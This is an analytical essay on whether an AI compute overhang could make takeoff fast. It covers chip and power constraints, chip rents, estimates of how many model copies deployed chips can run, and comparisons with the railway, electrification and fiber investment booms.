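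A lack of money isn't holding back chip production. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean, 2025) notes that Nvidia's 2025 earnings alone could pay for the previous three years of TSMC's capital expenditure. It calls this a "fab capex overhang", because buyers could afford far more chip factories, or fabs, than anyone has built. TSMC was slow to respond to the AI boom, which began in late 2022. Its capital expenditure didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025.

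Nvidia is securing supplies further ahead. Its purchase commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mostly because of multiyear memory contracts, according to 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). Such commitments give suppliers a reason to build factories, but the factories will produce little for the first few years.

### Power and construction

Chips add no compute until they are installed and powered. When an analyst asked in November how Nvidia allocates scarce chips, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, talked about land, power and buildings. Nvidia checks whether a customer can start running the chips in the quarter they arrive. Kress estimated that a one-gigawatt data center could earn nearly $50 billion a year, so opening it three months early would be worth more than $10 billion.

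At that price, companies can afford expensive ways around a shortage of electricity. Patel and Dean report that connecting a large new power source to the American grid takes more than five years, so some data centers generate their own power with gas turbines. The three largest turbine makers expected to sell about 100 gigawatts of capacity over five years for $100 billion. If AI companies paid twice as much, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of the manufacturers' capital expenditure at current rates. Power generation is about 7% of a data center's cost, so doubling its price would raise the total by about 7%.

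The turbine makers have reason to be cautious. They expanded in the early 2000s because they expected electricity demand to soar, and some nearly went bankrupt when orders collapsed. A new factory takes decades to repay its cost at ordinary profit margins, so the makers want buyers to accept more of the risk.

Workers may be harder to find than turbines. The 1.2-gigawatt site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, employed over 5,000 people during construction. At the same ratio, 100 gigawatts would require about 417,000 workers, and the United States has around 800,000 electricians. Higher pay can attract people from other construction work, and prefabrication can reduce the number needed on site, but neither would help much within the few months that matter most for a fast takeoff.

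### What chip rents show

Rents for existing chips show how much compute extra money can buy at short notice. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By then customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

At the higher rent, a dollar buys 28% less computation on the same chip. If a developer quadruples its budget and drives up rents by this much, it gets only 2.9 times as much compute. Rents kept climbing after March, and by November customers were renewing some leases on H100-generation chips at up to twice the original price.

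Rents on multiyear contracts for some of Nvidia's newest chips then fell 30 to 40% within weeks in late November, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). New American export controls had left more chips in the United States for the time being, while higher financing costs and delays in building data centers reduced demand. SpaceX cut its rents for small groups of chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. But Elon Musk said rents for the large groups that developers use to train big models were still rising.

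Construction delays can create a surplus of chips and a shortage of working data centers at the same time, so the fall in rents doesn't show that a leading developer could easily expand. A few weeks of falling prices are also too little evidence to predict how much capacity will be available in 2027 or 2028. They do show that headroom can grow as well as shrink, since a new regulation suddenly made more chips available to American buyers.

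### If human-level AI arrives first

If AI can replace a leading company's researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, takeoff will begin while spending on compute can still rise considerably. At the growth rates used above, OpenAI and Anthropic would together have 27% to 36% of the world's AI compute that year. A company with half of that could increase its compute at most five- to sevenfold, even by acquiring all the rest, and in practice by much less. But a clear demonstration of human-level AI would give investors and governments a strong reason to pay for more.

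A developer can also move its own chips from other work into training. If OpenAI still divides its compute as it did in recent years, final training runs use about a twentieth of it. In principle, devoting all its chips to a single run for a year would allow a run 20 times larger, but the company would have to give up all its sales and other research, so it is very unlikely to do so. Still, Epoch AI thought in 2025 that such transfers could keep training runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two, even if total compute grew more slowly.

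A jump in spending during takeoff would therefore speed it up, as the early investment argument implies. But raising spending as far as it can go before takeoff might not slow takeoff. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* assumes that takeoff begins at a fixed level of capability, which developers can reach through more spending, better chips or better algorithms. If they reach it by spending more, they need less progress on chips and algorithms beforehand, which leaves more of that progress to be made during takeoff.

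Suppose human-level AI requires six tenfold increases in effective compute. If spending provides three of them rather than one, chips and algorithms have to provide only three rather than five, so two more increases from chips and algorithms are still available when human-level AI arrives. AI systems doing research could then find the algorithmic part of those two very quickly, and the larger computer that trained the first human-level system could run more of these AI researchers.

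In the model, using up the spending headroom three times as fast before takeoff roughly doubles the maximum speed of takeoff. Most of this effect comes from the extra AI researchers. Without them, maximum speed rises by only about 10%. The inputs are partly arbitrary, and the post uses its numbers to illustrate the direction of the effects. A reader also objected that the model treats headroom as fixed, when it doubles every couple of years as the world makes more AI chips. If so, spending quickly now would slow takeoff more than the model allows, because it would leave less time for new headroom to build up.

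However, the post concludes that if human-level AI arrives late, an earlier increase in investment doesn't affect the speed of takeoff, because investment will have reached its maximum by then anyway.

### If the limit comes first

If AI spending reaches its limit before human-level AI arrives, further progress has to come from better chips and algorithms. A late takeoff would not necessarily be slow, however. The table shows how long it would take to raise effective compute 10,000-fold, Davidson's best guess for the gap between automating 20% of cognitive tasks and automating all of them. The first row uses the growth rates from the earlier example.

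| | Spending growth | Chip improvement | Algorithmic improvement | Time for 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headroom remains | 3.5-fold a year | 1.49-fold | 3-fold | 3.4 years |
| No headroom | None | 1.49-fold | 3-fold | 6.2 years |
| AI doubles chip production every year | 2-fold | 1.49-fold | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| AI speeds up algorithmic research fivefold | None | 1.49-fold | 243-fold | 1.6 years |

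Without further help from AI, takeoff takes nearly twice as long if spending stops growing. But AI could remove the limit by expanding chip production. Robots could build factories, and AI could design better equipment for them. Patel and Dean imagine a future where AI raises economic growth to 30% a year by 2035 and the leading company adds a gigawatt of capacity every week in 2036. AI would then use twice as much electricity as the United States now generates.

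This objection does little to support a *fast* takeoff. At 30% growth, world output doubles in less than three years, so a future like Patel and Dean's would probably meet Christiano's test for a slow takeoff before output doubled in a single year. For chip production to cause a fast takeoff, AI would have to cut the time needed to build a chip factory from years to months while the rest of the economy still looked fairly ordinary.

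A software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on existing chips, is a more serious objection because limits on factories, power and money don't directly stop it. In the last row of the table, research moves five times as fast, so five years of algorithmic progress happen in one. At a threefold gain per year of normal progress, that is a 243-fold gain, far more than spending growth ever added. According to Second Thoughts, AI may also begin to drive its own progress over the next few years, just as the supply of chips that industry can divert to AI runs low.

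The objection depends on how much algorithmic research needs *new* compute. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that slower growth in compute would leave researchers with fewer or smaller experiments, making new algorithms harder to find. If so, the limit on spending would also slow software progress, and the 6.2 years in the table could be too short. But if AI researchers can learn enough from experiments on existing chips, takeoff could be fast long after spending has leveled off. They would have many chips to work with, because a fleet that tripled every year from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030 would be about 240 times as large.

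## Deployed chips as a new overhang

Buying chips uses up a developer's spending overhang, but it also creates a new one, because a larger deployed fleet can start running a better model immediately. The size of this new overhang depends on how many copies of the model the fleet can run and how much work each copy can do.

### How many copies the training chips can run

Training a language model takes about 6PD operations, where P is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Running the finished model takes about 2P operations per token, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Training takes three times as many per token because the computer also has to work backward through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter. Dividing the cost of training by the cost of producing one token gives:

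**6PD / 2P = 3D**

In the time that training took, the same chips can therefore produce 3D tokens with the finished model. If training took T seconds and each AI worker produces r tokens a second:

**Simultaneous workers = 3D / (T × r)**

For example, if a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, its chips can produce 90 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or about 10 million a second. That is enough to run about one million copies of the model at ten tokens a second each, slightly faster than human thought, which Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts at about 380 words a minute. The copies can run all day, so together they work as many hours as three million people working eight-hour days.

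P cancels out because a larger model takes more computation to run but also needs more chips to train in the same time. In practice, developers usually train larger models on more text. If they use 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, a model ten times larger takes 100 times as much computation to train but only ten times as much to run. Its training chips can then run ten times as many copies as the smaller model's chips could.

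Lukas Finnveden, a researcher then at Open Philanthropy, applied this reasoning to the whole world in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023). He imagined a year-long training run on a quarter of the world's AI chips. He estimated that the same chips could then produce about 23 million tokens a second, enough to run roughly 500,000 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each. He treated this as a rough minimum, because a smaller training run would leave more of the world's chips free to run the model.

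Other estimates use different models and speeds. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) uses Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained on a cluster of about 24,000 H100 chips. *Counting AGIs* compares several earlier estimates, including Davidson's for GPT-4 and Aschenbrenner's for future human-level AI.

| Estimate | Model | Tokens a second for each copy | Copies or workers |
|---|---|---|---|
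| Davidson | GPT-4, on its training chips | 10 | 300,000 |
| Finnveden | The largest model the world could train in 2023 | 50 | 500,000 |
| *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* | Llama 3 70B, on its training cluster | 40 | 1.2 million |
| Aschenbrenner | Human-level AI, on the chips available when it arrives | About 1.7 | Perhaps 100 million |

Aschenbrenner's estimate is so large partly because he assumes that each worker needs few tokens. If each worker needed ten tokens a second instead, the same chips would support about 17 million workers.

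### A whole developer's fleet

A final training run uses only a small part of a large developer's chips. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them to run models. Epoch also estimated that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day, based on the speed of those chips and the number of messages ChatGPT sent.

A person thinks through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would equal the output of about 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a programming task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would equal the output of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate applies only to tasks that GPT-5 could already do.

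By the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. If all of them ran GPT-5 at the same rate, they would produce about 780 million tokens a second, enough for 78 million workers at ten tokens a second each. The table shows how quickly the number of workers falls as each row adds a less favorable assumption.

| Assumption | Simultaneous workers |
|---|---|
| Each worker uses ten tokens a second | 78 million |
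| An hour of human work takes 300,000 tokens | 9 million |
| Each worker keeps 25,000 tokens in view rather than 8,000 | 3 million |
| The model costs ten times as much to run per token | 300,000 |

The reductions overlap somewhat, because GPT-5's actual output already reflects some long requests. The number of tokens per hour of work is especially uncertain. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* notes that researchers have poor measurements of tokens per unit of useful work.

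Memory matters because models generate text one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read the model's parameters and a cache of data about the text so far. Copies of a model on the same machine can share the parameters, but each needs its own cache. The parameters of Kimi K2.6, a large open model, take up about 500 gigabytes. The caches for a thousand copies take up about 280 gigabytes if each copy has 8,500 tokens of context, but over 4,000 gigabytes if each has 128,000.

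Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much output falls as requests get longer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, could produce 20 billion tokens a second from Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token requests, 6 billion with 25,000-token requests, and only 500 million with 128,000-token requests. If OpenAI's workers needed 128,000 tokens of context, the last row of the table would fall to about 20,000. Memory limits chips less during training than when they generate text, because in training they can process many tokens of a passage at once. The 3D ratio counts only arithmetic, so it overstates how many copies the training chips can run.

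A larger model also reduces the number of copies that a fixed number of chips can run, because P no longer cancels. A commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* considers a model with 100 trillion parameters. Even if each copy's notes needed only 1% as much memory as the parameters, a million copies would need on the order of ten million chips.

The fleet can also grow quickly. Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to produce tokens from a given model to increase about 3.4-fold a year as companies install more and better chips. Better software increases that capacity further without new hardware. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson pointed out that a tenfold improvement in running efficiency would turn 30 million human-level AI workers into 300 million overnight.

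### Why many weaker AIs come first

The size of the jump depends on what the deployed chips are already running, as well as on how many there are. Finnveden argues that by the time one AI system can match a human expert, a huge number of weaker systems will already be doing useful work.

The argument starts from his minimum of 23 million tokens a second. If every token were worth a second of a researcher's thought, AI would do the work of 23 million researchers. The leading AI developers employ around 10,000 people, according to Epoch AI, and AI would match them if a token were worth only about 1/2,300 of a second. AI should therefore do more research than people do while each step of its reasoning is still much worse than a good researcher's. It could make up the difference by reasoning for a long time, dividing tasks among many copies, or producing many solutions and choosing the best.

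The first very capable model adds less to research if earlier models were already doing research on the same chips. Suppose there are 10,000 human researchers, and copies of a new model can do the work of a million more. If no AI did research before, the total rises 101-fold. If copies of the previous model were already doing the work of 300,000 people on those chips, the total rises only 3.3-fold.

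OpenAI already uses weaker AIs in its own work. Fortune (2026) reports that experiments per researcher there reached a record in August 2026, and that several teams stopped holding office hours for technical problems because AI agents now handle much of that work. But people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, and researchers hand over very little of the high-level planning. This is roughly the intermediate stage that Finnveden expected.

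His argument depends on quantity making up for quality. He acknowledges that if it can't, people might dominate AI research until AI becomes good enough to overtake them by a huge margin. Readers of *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* raised a similar doubt. One wrote that 100,000 copies of GPT-4 didn't seem to add up to a much smarter system, and another that identical copies could share blind spots. The post's author replied that developers can copy anything one system learns to all the others, which no human organization can do.

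Models that reason for a long time have since made it harder to distinguish many weak AIs from one strong one. A later review of Finnveden's post points out that extra computation can improve a model's answers as well as produce more of them. Finnveden replied that a long series of mediocre steps can still add up to good thinking, which leaves much of his argument intact. He conceded that "many mediocre AIs" might be a misleading description of such systems.

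His argument would fail if human-level AI came from a new algorithm that needed very little computation. If one gaming chip can run such a system, as Byrnes guesses, the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025 could run at least 16 million human-level systems soon after someone found the algorithm. Weaker versions of the new system would have done little work beforehand, so all of those chips would add to the jump.

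### Moving chips into research

Many of a developer's chips are already serving customers. OpenAI's revenue is about $50 billion a year, so diverting half of its customers' capacity for three months would cost around $6 billion if revenue fell in proportion. That is nearly a third of the $20 billion the company was struggling to raise in late 2026. Customers might also switch to a competitor permanently.

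Demand for AI is growing quickly, which makes deployed chips harder to spare for research. Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year, much faster than the capacity to produce them, though its measures of demand are rough. Anthropic has responded by reducing usage limits at peak hours. A developer also doesn't control every chip that runs its models. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own machines, which, according to Epoch AI, might add about a quarter to the compute OpenAI counts as its own. OpenAI couldn't simply move those machines to research.

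A small share of the deployed chips may be enough to create a large research staff. If the 7 million AI workers in Epoch AI's estimate could do AI research, about 0.15% of them would match the leading developers' 10,000 employees in number. The world's workforce is hundreds of times larger than 7 million, so a fleet of human-level AI could transform AI research well before it transformed the economy.

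Computing power for experiments would be much scarcer, because every researcher would need it to test ideas. Suppose a developer has one million chips and uses 500,000 to serve customers, 490,000 for experiments and training, and 10,000 to run AI researchers. The table shows how much faster research would go if the developer moved the 500,000 chips that serve customers either to experiments and training or to running AI researchers. In the middle column, the speed of research is proportional to the square root of the product of researchers and experiments.

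| New use for the customers' chips | Researchers and experiments matter equally | Only experiments limit progress |
|---|---|---|
| More AI researchers | 7 times as fast | No faster |
| More experiments | 1.4 times as fast | Twice as fast |

Davidson considers the need for experiments the strongest argument against expecting a sudden acceleration in AI research, but not a decisive one. With plenty of AI labor, researchers could check each experiment for mistakes before starting it, watch the results and stop as soon as they had an answer. They could also spend much longer analyzing what they found. Many improvements, such as better prompts and tools, don't require large experiments.

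Training a new model from scratch also takes time, but a developer making very rapid progress could accept a shorter run. If better software had raised efficiency 10,000-fold, training for one month instead of three would still leave a gain of more than 3,000-fold.

As in the AI Futures Project's model, progress on fixed hardware speeds up only if each doubling takes less time than the last. In Davidson's example, one AI researcher writes three papers in three months, and these double the number of copies that the same chips can run. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish in two months and progress speeds up. If it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows down. The limited evidence he cites, from image recognition, slightly favors acceleration.

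### OpenAI's case for moving early

If a larger fleet can make takeoff faster, it might be safer to reach human-level AI before the world has so many chips. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman wrote in February 2023, argues that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to adapt. Many people at OpenAI thought it would be safest if human-level AI arrived soon and takeoff was then slow. Altman expected an earlier arrival to mean a smaller compute overhang, and they thought it would also make coordination between developers easier.

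Hadshar and Lintz develop this argument in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, though neither fully accepts it. They think a late, slow takeoff would be safer still if people could be sure of getting one. But they see reasons a slow takeoff might be more likely if human-level AI arrives early. In 2023 there were only a few leading developers, all Western, and most took the risks of AI seriously. Training also needed so much computing power that others could easily tell who was doing it.

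The argument also assumes that a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it, because safety researchers could study much more powerful systems and governments could respond to dangers they had seen. Hadshar and Lintz suggest that a leading developer might therefore do better to use up all the available overhang, even if this brings human-level AI sooner. They also see a case for releasing models promptly, because holding one back could make the next public advance more sudden.

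A reader in an online discussion of OpenAI's statement quotes a comment by Christiano, a leading proponent of slow takeoff. Christiano said that losing a year now and gaining half a year later breaks even if the later time is worth twice as much. He agreed that later time is more valuable, but he thought faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3.

Another objection is that nobody can choose a slow takeoff. A company can make human-level AI arrive sooner, but if the speed of takeoff depends mainly on the technology, the company loses time to prepare without making takeoff slower. Some readers of OpenAI's statement also thought the release of ChatGPT had intensified competition, which would make coordination harder.

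### Altman's chip plans

The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that Altman's 2024 attempt to raise up to $7 trillion for chip production contradicted a statement OpenAI had made a year earlier. More chips would bring human-level AI sooner and give it more computing power to use when it arrived. Lovely didn't expect Altman to raise the full amount, but noted that even 1% would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment.

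The word "overhang" causes part of the confusion. *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023) suggests that people either define the term or avoid it, and proposes measuring how far developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. But a comment on the AI Impacts blog describes another use of the word, in which running a model is so cheap that one training run takes the world from no systems with a certain ability to many.

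These meanings give different answers about whether to hurry or to build more chips.

| Meaning of "overhang" | If human-level AI arrives early | If developers build many chips first |
|---|---|---|
| Room to increase the largest training runs quickly | Larger, because developers have more spending left to add | Smaller, because they have already spent much of the money |
| Copies that existing chips can run | Smaller, because there are fewer chips | Larger |
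| Gains still available from better algorithms | Larger if extra spending brought AI forward, smaller if better algorithms did | Larger if the chips bring AI forward before algorithms improve |

A reader of OpenAI's statement objected that the overhang would be large if human-level AI came soon, because developers could still greatly increase their use of compute. That is true of training budgets. Another reader took Altman to mean that after ten more years of hardware progress, human-level AI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. This interpretation fits OpenAI's argument much better. It also makes Lovely's criticism strong, because Altman couldn't consistently worry about a large supply of chips already existing when human-level AI arrives and also treat a huge increase in that supply as harmless.

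The best defense of the chip plan is that developers would use the new chips as factories made them, so each model would replace a slightly weaker one, as in Finnveden's argument. OpenAI has since moved toward this view. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that the company now expects human-level AI to emerge through continuous progress and wants to learn about safety from the systems it already has.

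Using the chips gradually makes each improvement in AI smaller, but the improvements won't necessarily come more slowly. If the fleet of deployed chips triples every year, human-level AI that arrives two years later will have nine times as many chips to run on. Weaker AIs may already be using all of them, so the new model might be only modestly better than its predecessor. AI research could still move much faster from then on than it would have with the smaller fleet.

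The kind of chip also matters. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) reported the first test results for Jalapeño, a chip OpenAI designed specifically for running models. It produced more tokens per unit of power than the commercial systems in the comparison. A fleet of such chips could run more copies of a new language model, but it might be less useful for training one or for running an algorithm that worked very differently.

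## Investment booms in railways, electricity and telecom fiber

British railways, American factory electrification and telecom fiber all attracted huge investment well before their full benefits arrived, and none had anything like a fast takeoff. They differ in how quickly people used the new capacity, which matters for deciding which of them AI spending most resembles.

### British railways in the 1840s

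In 1847, British investors spent £44 million building railways. Odlyzko (2010) calculates in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that this was 7.3% of national output and more than twice the country's military spending. It was also half of all British investment that year. Almost all the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. The same share of US output today would be roughly $2.4 trillion a year, while AI capital spending is about 3% of US output.

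Before Britain's railway boom of the 1840s, a smaller one in the 1830s had already connected most of the large cities. According to *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010), the earlier boom was wildly speculative but made money for its investors, and its success helped persuade people that a much larger one would also be profitable. From 1844 to 1848, Parliament authorized about 9,800 miles of new line, when only about 2,000 miles were in service.

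The railways' revenue would have had to rise from £6 million in 1845 to about £60 million by 1850 or 1852 to give investors the returns they hoped for. Odlyzko infers the £60 million figure from the planned size of the network and the profits people expected. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

The companies' official forecasts were less ambitious but still too optimistic. Traffic takers counted existing road and canal traffic to estimate how much a railway would carry. This method had worked very well in the 1830s, but in the 1840s revenue came in 30 to 40% below the projections, construction cost about 50% more than planned, and running costs took half of revenue instead of 40%. The table applies these errors to a line with a planned cost of £1 million and the 7% return that the official projections implied.

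| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | £1,000,000 | £1,500,000 |
| Revenue per year | £117,000 | £76,000 |
| Running costs per year | £47,000 | £38,000 |
| Profit per year | £70,000 | £38,000 |
| Return on the investment | 7% | 2.5% |

No single error would have ruined the line, but together they cut its return by almost two-thirds. Railway shares fell 64% between July 1845 and October 1849. Charlotte Brontë's shares, once worth £120, were down to £20. People who had bought the railways' bonds or preference shares almost always did well.

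Railway investment more than tripled in the two years after share prices peaked, partly because lines took years to approve and build. Later, when shareholders wanted to stop, finishing a line for a small return still seemed better than abandoning it and earning nothing. A year of record spending can therefore reflect what investors believed two or three years earlier. Spending by AI companies that have signed long contracts for chips and data centers may also reflect earlier beliefs.

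Most critics at the time asked where the country would find the money, workers and iron to build so many lines. Hardly anyone asked about the main problem, which was whether there would be enough passengers and freight. Odlyzko thinks investors could have worked out the answer from public information. Some economic historians dispute that investors were irrational, because share prices in the period followed dividends, expected growth and risk fairly closely.

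The railways themselves survived. By 1852 Britain had about 7,300 miles of line, roughly 60% of what it would have had if companies had built everything Parliament had approved.

| | Investment in the year | Miles in service | Revenue | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2,441 | £6.1 million | £2,499 |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 3,945 | £8.4 million | £2,129 |
| 1850 | £13.1 million | 6,621 | £12.7 million | £1,918 |
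| 1855 | £11.3 million | 8,280 | £20.5 million | £2,476 |
| 1860 | £10.9 million | 10,433 | £26.4 million | £2,530 |

Traffic caught up with the new capacity gradually. Total revenue rose about 8% a year in the 1850s, and revenue per mile didn't return to its 1845 level until 1856. Enthusiasts had imagined a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1851. Britain eventually had 24,000 miles in the early 1920s, about 70 years after that date.

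The railway network had obvious flaws, and people then and since have called it inefficient. Odlyzko (2016) argues that central planning in the 1840s would probably have produced a worse one, because few people understood how demand would develop.

### Electric motors in American factories

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery the next year. Yet steam engines still provided around 80% of the power for driving machinery in 1900, and electricity overtook steam only around 1920 (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*).

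Much of the delay came from how factories transmitted power. A steam engine turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. In the 1890s, one motor at a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms this way. This could save fuel or let a mill use power from a distant waterfall, but it didn't change how anyone worked. Engineers then divided machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Eventually they put a motor on every machine, so owners could arrange the machines in whatever order suited the work.

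The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous. He blames "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" designed for steam or water power (quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). His *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) extends the argument to computers. A technology with uses throughout the economy needs new equipment, skills, laws and ways of organizing work, and he thinks these typically take decades to put in place.

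Old buildings only partly explain why factories were slow to electrify. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) compares individual manufacturers in early-1900s North Carolina and finds that those that electrified raised their output and productivity relative to those that didn't. If the gains were available that early, something else must have held back the other factories, and the paper points to the need for better power transmission and financial markets. National figures in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment* fit this explanation, since they show that most early factory motors ran on electricity that the factory generated itself.

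| Year | Electric motors in factories | Share running on purchased electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 0.5 million horsepower | 37% |
| 1909 | 4.6 million horsepower | 36% |
| 1919 | 15.6 million horsepower | 57% |
| 1929 | 33.8 million horsepower | 64% |

The number of motors rose steadily, but productivity grew much less evenly. In the index that Devine uses, manufacturing output per hour of work rose 12% from 1909 to 1919 and then 72% from 1919 to 1929. Electricity wasn't the only cause, since factories adopted assembly lines and other new methods in the same years. Still, the growth of the 1920s is the closest thing to a jump in any of these three cases. Millions of motors were already in place, and better factory designs got far more out of them, much as a better algorithm can get more out of existing chips.

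Even this acceleration took a decade and was barely visible in national growth. The American economy grew about 2.9% a year in the 1920s, about as fast as the world economy grows now.

Electrification also had no single year of frantic building like 1847, because thousands of owners converted their factories at different times. Investors in power companies suffered a famous loss in 1932, when Samuel Insull's group of utilities collapsed. By then electric motors already provided more than three-quarters of the power for factory machinery, so the crash came after electricity was widely used.

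### Fiber in the late 1990s

After the United States opened its telecom markets to more competition in 1996, companies raced to lay optical fiber between cities. Odlyzko estimates that the new US long-distance networks cost on the order of $100 billion. That was about 1% of one year's national output, spread over several years, so the fiber boom was far smaller than the railway boom relative to the economy. Building was fastest near the end of the boom. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported in June 2001 that companies around the world had laid 100 million miles of fiber in two years for $35 billion.

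Better optics made the resulting glut much larger. A strand of fiber can carry several signals at once if each uses a different color of light, and engineers learned to use many more colors and to send data faster on each. Odlyzko finds in *What caused the telecom crash* that from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fiber grew fivefold and each strand's capacity grew about 100-fold. Total potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

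The fourfold figure follows from growth rates that Odlyzko and a colleague published in 1998. The table sets total traffic in 1997 at 100 and assumes that each kind of traffic kept growing at the same rate for four years.

| Kind of traffic | 1997 | Growth per year | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Private business lines and data networks | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
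| Total | 100 | | 399 |

Many people in the industry wrongly believed that Internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. If it had doubled every three months, it would have grown 16-fold a year and about 65,000-fold in four years, and even a 500-fold increase in capacity would have been much too small. They made the error worse by applying this rate to the whole network, although the Internet was only a tenth of it.

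Estimates of how much fiber was unused vary. The Deseret News article said only 5% of the fiber in the ground was active. Another popular figure, from a March 2001 Merrill Lynch study, was that carriers were using just 3% of their active capacity. In Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?*, a fiber manufacturer called such figures too pessimistic and said analysts misunderstood how carriers use their networks. The manufacturer had an interest in selling fiber, but its objection was reasonable. Digging a trench costs far more than adding strands to the cable, so it makes sense for carriers to lay spare strands. A few years later, an analyst told Wired that companies had equipped about 11% of the fiber between major American and European cities to carry traffic.

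Prices show the glut more clearly. *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* (Mark, 2002) reported a finding by the research firm TeleGeography that the price of capacity between major cities in the US and Europe had fallen about 70% a year for three years. That adds up to a fall of about 97%. Lightwave's *Bandwidth price collapse* reported that some wholesale prices were 99% lower than when companies built the networks two or three years earlier. Several of the builders went bankrupt, including Global Crossing and WorldCom in 2002, even though the industry's total revenue from telecom services kept rising. They had built far more capacity than customers would pay for.

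Unused fiber was an overhang in this debate's sense, because anyone with a new use for it could have started immediately and cheaply. Yet use did not suddenly jump. Odlyzko found that Internet traffic roughly doubled each year even where networks had plenty of spare capacity, as on the transatlantic links of the Swiss academic network SWITCH. To send much more, people needed faster connections to their homes and offices, which were scarce. Doubling each year, traffic would have taken about seven years to close a 125-fold gap with capacity, even if nobody had added capacity in the meantime.

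The fiber case counts against the idea that spare capacity alone causes a jump. It is weaker evidence about what happens when someone finds a much better way to use the capacity. Data traffic depended on millions of people changing their habits, whereas an AI company can put a better model on its chips within days and use it for its own research.

### Perez's cycle

The economist Carlota Perez built a general theory from episodes like these in her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. She counts five technological revolutions since the 1770s, each lasting about half a century.

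In what Carlota Perez calls the installation period, financiers back many competing companies and pay for new infrastructure. Eventually they expect more than the companies can earn, and the market crashes. Governments and businesses then adapt rules and institutions to the new technology. In the deployment period, established producers take over from financiers, and the technology spreads through the economy using the infrastructure already built. On this account, an AI crash would be a normal step on the way to widespread use.

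The railways of the 1840s and the fiber of the 1990s fit this theory fairly well, but the evidence for it depends on which booms one counts. The British railway boom of the 1830s made money for its investors, and another boom came in the 1860s, well into what Perez treats as the deployment period. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) reports that this later boom added about as much track as the 1840s boom.

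Electricity fits Perez's cycle even less well. She puts the turning point of the revolution that included it in the mid-1890s. In 1899 electric motors still amounted to only about 5% of horsepower in American factories, so the factories installed nearly all of their motors after the crash that was supposed to end the installation period. Economists have also built formal models in which a technology of this kind raises growth without a slump or surge. With only five revolutions to study and some freedom in choosing the dates, it's hard to test whether the cycle is a regular pattern.

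Perez's theory also leaves open whether the present AI boom is the installation period of a new revolution or a late stage of the computer revolution, which she dates from 1971. Those readings have different implications for whether a crash is coming.

### How AI spending compares

Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, observes that people who see some good in bubbles often cite the railways. In the simple version of the story, some investors lost heavily but Britain got its railways. Harford, an economist and journalist, put this to Odlyzko and to William Quinn and John Turner, who wrote a history of financial bubbles, and found them "less sanguine". The figures above give some support to both sides. The lines were useful for generations, but a return of 2.5% suggests that many were not worth building so soon.

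In one respect, AI now looks remarkably like the railways at their peak.

| | British railways, 1847 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in the year | £43.9 million | About $1 trillion |
| Share of national output | 7.3% (Britain) | About 3% (United States) |
| Revenue in the year | £8.4 million | Nearly $200 billion |
| Investment divided by revenue | 5.2 | About 5 |
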